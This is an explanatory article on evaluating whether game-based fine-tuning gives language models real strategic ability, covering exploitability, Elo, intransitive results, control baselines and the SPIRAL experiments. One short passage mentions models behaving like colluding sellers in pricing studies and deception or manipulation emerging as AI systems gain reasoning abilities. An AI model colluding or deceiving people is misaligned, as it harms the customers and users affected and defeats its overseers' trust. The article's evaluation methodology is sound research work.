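# Measuring emergent strategic capability in language models: how to tell new abilities from gains on narrow game benchmarks

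## What is claimed when a model is said to have gained a strategic capability?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word is to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then usually train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or do a particular job well. In recent years, researchers have used games such as tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and haggling over goods for this further training. The model reads a description of the position, writes out its reasoning and names a move, and a game program works out who won. After a few hundred rounds of this training, the model usually wins more often. Whether it has also become a better strategist is a separate question that is harder to answer.

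### How a model learns from games

The base model is the model before the game training, and the fine-tuned model is the model after it. The base model may be a raw text predictor or may already follow instructions. This difference matters because a raw predictor often fails to give a usable answer.

There are two main ways to fine-tune a model. In imitation training, which the literature calls supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good play and adjusts the model until it tends to produce the same responses. In reinforcement learning, the model plays without examples and receives a score at the end of the game. The training procedure then makes the moves that led to good results more likely and the others less likely.

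*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared small open models trained by reinforcement learning with copies that had imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model. The reinforcement learning used tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker (poker cut down to three cards and a single bet). Other teams use one method after the other. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first had a small model imitate a larger teacher and then let it learn from its own games.

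Reinforcement learning on games also needs an opponent. In self-play, the model plays against current or earlier copies of itself, so the opponent improves as fast as the learner does. The alternative is a fixed opponent, such as another company's model, which does not change during training.

### Policies, payoffs and good play

A player's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The rule can include chance, such as a one-in-three chance of bluffing with any weak hand. The payoff is what a player gets at the end, such as money, points, or +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

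A situation is strategic when each player's payoff depends on what the others do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma as a test case. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other side's loss, as in a bet between two friends. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, since both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Games also differ in whether they have hidden information. Poker does because players can't see each other's cards, while chess players see the whole board.

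Two further ideas, best response and equilibrium, are easiest to see in a small game. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play repeated hide-and-seek, in which both sides choose between two actions at the same time. The seeker gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and the hider gets the reverse. If the hider picks the first action with probability *q*, a seeker who also picks it can expect *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points per round. When *q* is 0.7, a seeker who always picks the first action can expect 0.4 points per round, or 20 points over a match of 50 rounds. No other policy has a higher expected score against this hider, so always picking the first action is the best response.

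It is also a bad policy in general, because a hider who notices it can switch to the second action and win every round. The only safe policy for either player is to choose each action half the time. When both do so, neither can gain by changing alone, and game theorists call such a pair of policies an equilibrium. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that safety. So a model can "play well" by earning the most from its current opponent or by giving no opponent a way to exploit it, and it may improve at one while getting worse at the other.

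### The claim under test

*GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes strategic reasoning as pursuing an objective while others have interests that may diverge from one's own. A strategic capability, in the sense that matters for game training, is the ability to choose well in such situations against opponents and in games that the model did not meet in training. The claim under test is that the training increased this ability.

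Published results usually support a narrower claim. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* that their method raised the average win rate against four opponents by about 30% over the comparison methods and won 54.76% of games against GPT-4 across six games. They present this as better strategic reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested their models against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on six games, including three used in training. The base model averaged an 18.7% win rate, and the model trained on all three games averaged 59.5%. Public rankings of finished models also rely on inferring abilities from wins. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Google DeepMind and Kaggle use chess to measure logical thinking, poker to measure how models handle risk, and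 the party game Werewolf to measure social skills such as detecting deception.

Better strategic reasoning is one possible explanation for an observed increase in win rate. Another is that the model has learned something real but too narrow to count as a strategic capability. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns from a card game that a king beats a queen. Knowing this helps the model win hands but is no use in a negotiation.

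### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call this kind of new ability "emergent", which causes confusion because the word has at least two common meanings.

One claim is that the ability appeared abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Its examples include three-digit arithmetic, where versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). People apply the same idea to a single training run when results stay flat for many steps and then rise sharply. Some of these jumps may come from the scoring rule and not from the model, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines this dispute.

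The other meaning concerns what the developers trained for. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". By this definition, an ability can develop gradually and still be emergent if the developers didn't train for it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find both usages in the literature. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, count at least four, one of which is any property that a model learned from its training text.

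Either meaning can apply without the other. A model that trains on tic-tac-toe and suddenly masters it has improved abruptly, but at something its developers trained directly. If the same model slowly becomes a better negotiator, the change is gradual and nobody trained for it. Most claims about game training are of this second kind. Supporting them requires showing that the improvement extends beyond the training games, and the shape of the learning curve provides little evidence of that.

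### Five other ways to win more often

The simplest rival explanation is that the model learned the rules and the answer format. A model that names an illegal square, or gives its move in a form the game program cannot read, loses however good its reasoning was. The *SPIRAL* results show strong signs of this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of Kuhn Poker games, while random play won 24.5% and 31.3%. Invalid answers can push a model below random play much more easily than bad reasoning can. The results for Pig Dice, a game of pushing one's luck with a die, are more striking. The base model won 0.2% of games, and a copy trained only on tic-tac-toe won 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe teaches nothing about dice, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model also won 97.6%, which suggests that most of the jump came from learning to give valid answers. Some developers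 plan for this. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) begins with imitation training whose stated purpose is to make the model keep to the rules, and only then moves on to self-play. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) left smaller models out of its experiments partly because they could not follow game rules or formatting requirements.

A model may also have learned to beat particular opponents. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% at training step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. They interpreted the rise as the model exploiting a static opponent, but the win rate would also have risen if the model were truly improving. Stronger evidence for their interpretation is that this model gained less on separate reasoning tests than the model trained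 through self-play. In the hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues, one model that had undergone reinforcement learning earned +38.3 points per 50-round match as seeker against an opponent that repeats a winning choice and switches after a loss, but −8.6 against GPT-5.4. These scores show that the model's skill was narrow, but not how training changed it, because there were no matching scores from before training.

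Recall is a third possibility. The internet is full of advice on tic-tac-toe, and game theorists solved Kuhn Poker decades ago, so training may teach a model only to retrieve what it once read. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, note that well-known games often appear in a model's training data. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, found that their untrained model did well on textbook games with familiar names. When they gave it anonymous payoff tables and asked for equilibrium policies, it came close enough on 34% of tables with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts.

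Another explanation is elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already had. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. They then gave the base model 64 tries at each problem. It solved all 29 at least once, though a single try succeeded only 23.5% of the time. The base model could already produce correct answers, and training made them more frequent. This need not hold for all training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite for its own method, and reports gains even when the models get 256 attempts. Under elicitation, unlike the other rival explanations, the fine-tuned model really does play better, but training did not create the ability.

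The last explanation is chance, which affects both testing and training. Nie and colleagues used 50 test games for each table size, which gives a success rate with a standard error of up to 7.1 percentage points, so modest differences can be noise. They also ran the same reinforcement learning procedure three times, changing only the training seed, the random starting point of the run. On tables with five actions per player, the three resulting models succeeded on 58%, 40% and 14% of games, so a team that did only one run could have reported any of these rates.

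Several of these explanations can hold at once, and each calls for its own test.

| Explanation of the higher win rate | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model learned the rules and answer format | Compare it with a control model that also makes legal, readable moves but has had no training in strategy |
| It exploits particular opponents | Play it against held-out opponents, which had no part in training or in choosing the model |
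| It recalls a known game | Change the rules or payoffs, or generate new games |
| Training brought out an existing ability | Sample the base model many times and see whether it already finds the same play |
| The difference is chance | Repeat the training with other seeds and play enough games to put an interval around the margin |

Passing all five would still not show how the model wins. A player can profit from simple patterns without understanding what the opponent is doing, so Xie and colleagues ask models to forecast the opponent's next move, and they score that forecast separately from the payoff.

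### What a wrong verdict costs

Developers and researchers already use language models in roles that require strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues point to experiments in which models run small commerce operations or trade in simulated marketplaces, and to pricing studies in which models behaved like colluding sellers. If narrow skill is mistaken for general ability, a company could trust a model to negotiate with people who behave nothing like its training opponents. Safety researchers could also conclude that a model can deceive or outmanoeuvre people when it has only learned to win one card game.

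A false negative can be worse, since it leaves people unprepared. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, list deception and manipulation among the harmful behaviours that appear as AI systems gain autonomous reasoning abilities, and a weak test can miss such abilities. Costarelli and colleagues (2024) found a harmless example. In their tests, GPT-4 ranked below random play overall, largely because it lost every match of the game *Sea Battle*. When they prompted it to reason step by step before moving, it went from the worst model at *Sea Battle* to the best.

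## What does a win rate against an opponent show?

The 59.5% win rate that Liu and colleagues reported against Gemini 2.0 Flash depends on both the trained model and Gemini, so it can change if either one does. Even in a very simple game, a player's results can differ widely from one opponent to the next.

### One policy, different payoffs

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. A player who always picks paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 per round. This is the best response, because always picking rock would average 0 and always picking scissors −0.25. But against an opponent who always plays scissors, always picking paper loses 1 point every round.

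Uniform play, which means picking each move a third of the time, averages 0 against every opponent, because one of the three moves wins, one loses and one ties whatever the opponent plays. A player can also compromise by picking paper half the time and playing uniformly otherwise. This mix scores half of what "always paper" scores, so it averages +0.125 a round against the rock-heavy opponent and −0.5 against constant scissors.

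A team that tested these three policies only against the rock-heavy opponent would rank "always paper" first and uniform play last. Testing them against an opponent that always plays scissors would reverse the order.

Calculating a policy's exploitability starts from the value of the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0. The exploitability of a policy π is the value *v* minus the policy's worst-case payoff:

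exploitability(π) = *v* − min over σ of *u*(π, σ)

Here *u*(π, σ) is the average payoff of π against an opponent who plays σ, and the minimum is over every policy the opponent could choose.

| Policy | Payoff against the rock-heavy opponent | Worst-case payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper half the time, otherwise uniform | +0.125 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |

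The rock-heavy opponent has an exploitability of 0.25, which is what "always paper" wins from it. So the payoff measures the opponent's weakness. "Always paper" is four times as exploitable as the opponent it beats.

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy's worst case can be found by checking three opponents, because one that always plays rock, always plays paper or always plays scissors will do the most damage. Larger games have far too many policies to check, so researchers train an opponent to beat the model and may still miss the most damaging one. This definition of the worst case also depends on the game being zero-sum. In a negotiation, the opponent who hurts the model most may have to ruin its own payoff to do so, which few real opponents would do.

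Low exploitability isn't enough to make a good player either. Uniform play has an exploitability of 0, the best possible score, but never profits from an opponent's mistakes. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) therefore scored players on both average payoff and exploitability. The test pool held 43 programs from rock-paper-scissors tournaments, some deliberately weak. Several learning methods, including some built on language models, found good counter-strategies but still lost to the best programs in the pool.

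The same dependence on the opponent appears in games that are not zero-sum. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) matched ten open models against one another in five games. One was Chicken, in which a player who dares does well if the other gives way and badly if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the daring version averaged 69.6 and the two cautious ones 87.5 and 87.3. If more of the other models had given way, the daring version would have scored higher without playing differently.

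### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Rankings of game players usually average over many opponents by using Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player *i* has a rating *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the predicted chance that *i* beats *j* is 1 / (1 + 10^((*r<sub>j</sub>* − *r<sub>i</sub>*)/400)). A lead of 400 points means a predicted win rate of 91%. After each game, the system moves a player's rating up or down in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. The ratings settle when each player's total predicted wins equal its actual wins.

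A single rating per player can describe a pool of players only if skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every player wins 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other, which averages 50%. Elo therefore rates all three equally and predicts 50% for every match, which is off by 20 percentage points.

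This also happens among real Go programs. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, looked at results among eight of them, including several versions of AlphaGo. A version that relied on a network for judging positions won 70% of its games against one that relied on a network for proposing moves. The move-proposing version beat a rival program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the position-judging version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

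An average win rate also depends on how many opponents of each kind are in the pool. If two copies of B join the cycle of A, B and C, A faces three Bs and one C. Its average win rate rises from 50% to (3 × 70% + 30%) / 4 = 60%, although A hasn't changed. C, which loses to B, falls to 40%. If every pair plays equally often, Elo now rates A about 57 points above B and 113 above C, which implies that A will beat C about 66% of the time, but A actually wins 30%. A team adds near-copies like this when it fills its test pool with saved versions of a single model.

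### Separating strength from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of results into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Ratings can express only the transitive part. They first convert each win rate *p* into log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about +0.85 and 30% becomes about −0.85. A player's rating is its average log-odds against everyone in the pool, including itself, which counts as 0. For a match between *i* and *j*, the transitive part is *i*'s rating minus *j*'s, and the cyclic part is the rest of the log-odds.

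In the 70% cycle, each player's log-odds are 0 against itself, +0.85 against the player it usually beats and −0.85 against the player it usually loses to. These average 0, so every rating is 0 and the results are entirely cyclic. If A still beat B and B still beat C 70% of the time, the results would be entirely transitive only if A beat C with log-odds of 0.85 + 0.85, which is a win rate of 84.5%. Elo can reproduce a table of results exactly only if the log-odds add up this way for every three players.

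Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two ways to handle the cyclic part. One of them, multidimensional Elo, gives each player extra numbers that describe which opponents it does unusually well or badly against. With two extra numbers per player, it correctly predicted the favourite in all three Go pairings. The method helps predict matches, but copies of a player can still distort the ratings.

Their remedy for copies is Nash averaging, which treats the choice of opponents as a game. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of the agents in the pool, and each receives the average log-odds of its mixture beating the other's. An equilibrium mixture is one that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each agent's score is its average log-odds of beating that mixture.

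For the original cycle, the equilibrium puts a third of the weight on each player. With three Bs in the pool, A and C keep a third each and the Bs share the remaining third, a ninth each. A's score is therefore 0 in both pools, and A, B and C stay tied. If one player has better than even odds against every other player, it gets all the weight, and everyone's score is their result against that player.

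The method can change conclusions about real systems. Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of it to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied for first place. They took this as a sign that earlier reports of better-than-human play were partly due to a set of games that suited the programs.

Nash averaging still depends on the pool. An agent that no other agent in the pool can beat may lose badly to an opponent outside it, so a good score doesn't imply low exploitability. Balduzzi and colleagues also note that the weights can jump after a small change in the results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on only a few of the tasks for which there is data, and uses methods from voting theory instead.

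*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are transitive but not additive. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The order is clear, but Elo would predict 84.5% for the last match from the first two results. The split by Balduzzi and colleagues would assign some of this mismatch to the cyclic part even though there is no cycle. A poor fit to Elo is therefore weak evidence that players beat each other in a circle.

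*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that if the results have a cyclic part, the final ratings also depend on who plays whom, and the range of possible ratings widens as the cyclic part grows. It proposes the ratio of the cyclic part to the transitive part as a warning sign, with values above 1 meaning that cycles dominate the game. But calculating the ratio requires an estimated win rate for every pair of players. A developer who has those win rates can simply publish them, so that readers can see which opponents a trained model improved against.

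### Exploiting an opponent can itself be a skill

Winning by exploiting a weak opponent can be evidence of strategic ability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always follows the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average, so a player has to exploit a pattern in the opponent's moves to come out ahead. If a model meets an unfamiliar opponent, works out its pattern during play and uses it to win, the model has adapted to another agent, which is a large part of what people mean by strategy. A fixed policy of always playing paper also beats an opponent that favors rock, but it involves no such adaptation.

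Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared this kind of adaptation in people and in four language models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Each match was 300 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against one of 15 simple bots. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the equilibrium is still to choose each move at random with equal probability. Each model played every bot 20 times, making 90,000 moves per model. Before each move, the model received the rules, the full history of the match and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. The human results came from 411 people who had played the same bots for Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul's *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024).

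Seven of the bots were nonadaptive and followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could win at least 90% of rounds. Random play wins about 33% of rounds. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reports the win rates of the 218 people who faced these seven bots.

| What the bot's next move depends on | Number of bots | Human win rate |
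|---|---|---|
| Its own last move, or the player's last move | 4 | 57.9% to 66.5% |
| Its own last move and whether it won, lost or tied | 2 | 41.3% and 39.7% |
| The last result and how it changed its move the round before | 1 | 34.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did overall, and their lead was especially clear against the two bots in the middle row. They also reached a near-optimal win rate earlier in the match, although people eventually reached a similar level. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the match went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make good use of a long history. Neither people nor any of the models did much better than chance against the hardest bot.

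A fixed policy can't easily explain the results of the three stronger models. One of the bots usually plays the move that beats its own last move, and another usually plays the move that loses to it. After a bot plays rock, the right reply is scissors against the first bot and rock against the second. A player who always used the correct reply to the first bot would tie with the second in about 90% of rounds. Doing well against both, with a win rate that climbs during the match, is good evidence that a model is learning from its opponent's behaviour.

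The comparison with people is harder to interpret because the models had a complete written record of the match, while people saw each result as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. A better win rate may partly reflect better access to the history. There are also no scores from before training to compare with, as in the hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues.

### Knowing the pattern or finding it

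You also can't tell from a high win rate whether a player discovered the opponent's rule or already knew it. Cross and colleagues showed this with an agent called Hypothetical Minds, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The agent writes down guesses about the opponent's rule, checks them against the opponent's next moves, and acts on the one that predicts best. It won 74% to 77% of rounds against most of the simplest bots but did worse than chance against the one that copies the player's last move. Without the steps for forming and checking guesses, it won 14% to 50% of rounds against the four simplest bots. When Cross and colleagues told the full agent each bot's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots.

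For GPT-4o, then, the hard part was thinking of the right rule. A model that had met these bots in training could skip that part, like the agent that received the rule in advance. So exploiting an opponent is evidence of skill only when the opponent is new to the model.

The other eight bots in the study were adaptive. They counted patterns in the player's past moves, predicted the next move and always played the one that would beat it. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) introduced these bots and tested them on 194 students. The simplest bots kept three counts, such as how often the player repeated a move, and the most complex kept 27.

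A player can beat even an adaptive bot, because its response is predictable. If the player has usually followed rock with paper, the bot predicts paper and plays scissors, so the player can win by repeating rock. Doing so changes the bot's counts of the player's moves, so the player has to keep adjusting. Brockbank and Vul found that students could beat the simple bots this way but reliably lost to the complex ones.

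Wang and colleagues found that win rates were generally lower against the adaptive bots. People and GPT OSS 120B won less often against the two hardest bots than a uniformly random player would have, which means the bots were exploiting them. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 did only slightly better than random against those bots. This shows that the three models were hard to exploit but leaves open whether they understood the bots.

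To explain why some players did better, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score. The program for human players counted only how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 looked back two moves. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models won more because they kept richer models of their opponents, but they caution that a program can predict behaviour well without matching what happens inside the player.

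A player could also get the same wins more simply, by learning through trial and error which move works best after each combination of moves in the previous round. This doesn't require forecasting the opponent. The programs for people, the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 all included a table of which of the player's own moves had worked after each combination. There are nine combinations, and knowing the best reply to each is enough to beat six of the seven nonadaptive bots. Only the hardest bot requires looking further back, which may be why everyone failed against it.

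A capable player should also know when to stop exploiting an opponent. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested this with a horse-racing game. Each player has seven horses of different speeds and sends out one unused horse per round, and the faster horse wins the point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Because language models are poor at making random choices, Yang offered each model a randomly selected horse every round and measured how often it accepted. The stronger models among the five ignored the random horse to exploit weaker, predictable opponents, and moved back towards random play against opponents of similar strength. However, each pair played only ten tournaments under each prompt. The stronger models also randomised most clearly when the prompt told them that random play was the equilibrium, so they could use the strategy when told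 about it, but the experiment provides little evidence that they would find it on their own.

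## What should the fine-tuned model be compared with?

A fine-tuned model's 60% win rate is much stronger evidence of strategic ability if a player with no strategy wins 10% of its games than if that player wins 58%. Researchers therefore compare the model with controls, which are other players that face the same opponent under the same conditions. Each control shares some features with the fine-tuned model but lacks the one being tested. If a control wins just as often, the model's win rate is not evidence that the missing feature helped it win.

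| Control | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random legal play | Obeying the rules is enough to win this often |
| A simple heuristic | A short fixed rule is enough |
| The base model | The model already played this well |
| The base model with its invalid moves repaired | Training only reduced the number of invalid moves |
| A model trained only on rules and format | Learning the rules and answer format would have helped as much |
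| The instruction-tuned version of the same model | General training in following instructions would have helped as much |
| Imitation training on the same games | Copying good games is enough |

A solver, which is a program that calculates the best possible play, is also useful, but as an upper limit.

### Random play and simple rules

A random legal player chooses each move at random from the legal ones. It has no strategy, but it never loses by making an invalid move (one that is illegal or that the game program can't read). *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) included such a player in its comparison of 17 language models on eight games. Each pair of players met 20 times per game and swapped seats halfway, because moving first is often an advantage. A model that does worse than the random player is failing at something more basic than strategy, such as making valid moves.

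The random player's win rate also indicates how strong the test opponent is. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, random play won 24.5% of tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A player who makes no mistakes never loses at tic-tac-toe, so Gemini must have blundered or given invalid answers in about a quarter of those games. Beating it more than half the time is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

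A simple heuristic is harder to beat than random play, so it makes a better baseline. For tic-tac-toe, the heuristic could be to complete a line if possible, block the opponent's line if necessary, and otherwise prefer the centre and the corners. For Kuhn Poker, it could be to fold the jack against any bet and always call with the king. If the heuristic wins as often as the fine-tuned model, we can't conclude from the win rate that the model learned anything deeper than these simple rules.

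This matters even when the model writes out sensible reasoning. Liu and colleagues illustrate what their model learned by quoting its reasoning in Kuhn Poker when it holds a jack and the opponent has bet. Because the jack is the lowest card, calling loses two chips and folding loses one, so the model folds. The reasoning is correct, but the heuristic makes the same move without any calculation.

### Invalid moves

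The base model is the most natural control because it differs from the fine-tuned model only in the training under study. If the two play enough games under the same conditions, any difference in their results comes from that training. It is still unclear what the training changed, mainly because of invalid moves.

Suppose that a model makes a valid move with probability *v* on each of its *n* turns, and that it wins a share *s* of the games it gets through without an error. If an invalid move loses the game, errors are independent and the opponent makes none, the model's win rate is

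*W* = *v<sup>n</sup>* × *s*

Suppose a model has four turns per game, makes a valid move 80% of the time, and wins half of its error-free games and none of the others. It gets through only 41% of games without an error, so it wins about 20% overall. If training raises its rate of valid moves to 99% and changes nothing else, it wins 48%. Its win rate more than doubles, although it is no better at choosing among valid moves.

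Now suppose training also makes the model play slightly better, so it wins 55% of its error-free games. Its overall win rate is then about 53%, roughly 32 points above the base model's. Fewer invalid moves account for 27.5 of those points, and better play accounts for about 5. Someone who saw only the two win rates could easily credit all 32 points to strategy.

Longer games make the problem worse. In Lin and colleagues' games, tic-tac-toe lasted 7 turns on average and Othello 63, counting both players. A model that makes valid moves 99% of the time would get through its four turns of tic-tac-toe without an invalid move in 96% of games, but through its 32 turns of Othello in only about 72%.

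One remedy is to repair the base model's invalid moves during testing, so that it can finish its games. There are several ways to do this, and each has a cost:

- The game program can reject the move and let the model try again. This gives the model extra time to think, so the fine-tuned model should get the same chance.
- The program can substitute a random legal move. This makes a model with many errors look more like a random player than it is.
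- The researchers can compute how likely the model is to name each legal move and play the likeliest. This avoids errors completely, but it may bypass the written reasoning on which the model relies.

Excluding every game with an invalid move could leave a sample that is easier than average, because errors may be more common in long or complicated games. Evaluators also need to account for the opponent's errors, because a fine-tuned model can win by making legal moves until its opponent makes an invalid one.

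### Training that leaves out the strategy

Repairing moves helps the base model only during testing. A stricter control gives it further training that teaches the rules and the answer format but no strategy. One way to do this is to have the base model imitate random legal moves written in the required format.

Imitation stages in published work usually teach more than the rules and format. The first stage of *Foresight Optimization* is meant to keep the model to the rules, but it draws the examples for each player from games that player won, so the model is trained on good play as well as legal play. If reinforcement learning improves on that model, the improvement is unlikely to come from learning the format, but it will understate how much strategy the model learned across both stages.

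A control can also leave out only the part of the game that involves another agent. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* trains models on a word game in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word. It also trains models on 20 Questions and a similar game about guessing a city. In both, the player has to test hypotheses and choose informative questions, but doesn't need to predict what the other side will do. If these models improved as much as those trained on the word game, the benefit would come from general practice in reasoning through dialogue.

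The instruction-tuned version of the same model is easier to obtain, because the developer has often released it. It can follow directions and usually gives readable answers, so comparing against it is a good check on whether the game training did anything more. However, the comparison doesn't control for format alone, because instruction tuning often includes maths and other reasoning tasks, which may also make the model a better player. A cleaner design is to start the game training from the instruction-tuned model and measure what that training adds.

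The fine-tuned model can be compared with a copy trained only to imitate good play in the same games. If the copy does equally well, trial and error against an opponent wasn't necessary. For the comparison to be fair, both models need similar amounts of training and examples of similar quality. This is hard to arrange because a self-play model produces its own games, while an imitating model needs games from a teacher.

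### A solver as the upper limit

A solver can find perfect play for small games. When both sides play perfectly, tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and the first player in Kuhn Poker loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Running the solver against the fine-tuned model's opponent shows how well the model could have done. If a perfect tic-tac-toe player beat Gemini in 65% of games and drew the rest, a model that won 60% would be close to the limit.

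An equilibrium strategy doesn't always win the most against a weak opponent, as rock-paper-scissors showed, so the best response to that opponent is a second useful limit. Both are harder to calculate for larger games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, 2026) released exact exploitability calculations for five large games and used them to compare learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. Those methods didn't involve language models, but the same calculations could score a language model if researchers can extract its probability of choosing each move.

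Lin and colleagues similarly used programs to check individual steps. They split each decision into two or three smaller questions with definite answers, because a model can give nonsensical reasoning and still pick the right move, or play well all game and lose through one mistake. In Surround, where each player steers a growing line and must not hit anything, the model has to list the free squares next to its position and determine whether each move leaves a safe path of at least ten squares. GPT-4o scored only 0.52 out of 1 on such questions across the games.

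These scores help explain why a model wins or loses. But the prompts taught the models human strategies and told them which questions to answer, so the scores test whether a model can carry out a strategy much more than whether it can find one.

### How SPIRAL trained its models

*SPIRAL* is a useful example of these controls because Liu and colleagues compared their models with random play, the base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained by imitation.

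Their main base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw text predictor from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. It learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources, such as wood and gold, that each values differently. The same model played both sides, with instructions telling it which role it had. Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each, which ran for about 25 hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

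The model received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and only at the end of the game. This causes a difficulty when one side has a natural advantage, because the model can get credit for its seat instead of its moves. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average *b* of the results for each game and each seat. After a game with result *R*, they updated it as

*b* ← 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*

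and trained on the difference *R* − *b*. If going first at tic-tac-toe earns +0.3 on average and going second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second.

Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost nothing after 200 steps, and its accuracy on maths problems fell from 35% to 12%. The first version of the paper, from 2025, adds that the model was still learning to play the game. A model can therefore get better at winning while losing the written reasoning that was supposed to improve.

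For the final test, Liu and colleagues played the models against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 2025 version of the paper reports 512 matches with a randomly chosen starting player, but it is unclear whether that is the number for each game or the total. The March 2026 version gives no number. They chose the best saved model by its results against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is closely related to the test opponent.

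### What SPIRAL's models won

The base model did worse than random play at both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker, which suggests that it made invalid moves. Liu and colleagues don't explain in either version of the paper how the final test scored such moves. They mention that the model sometimes won during training because its opponent made an invalid move, so an invalid move apparently lost the game there.

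The length of the games is another clue. When the base model played itself, games lasted 1.69 moves on average. A win at tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves and a hand of Kuhn Poker takes at least two, so many of these games must have ended on the first move, most likely because the game program couldn't accept the model's answer.

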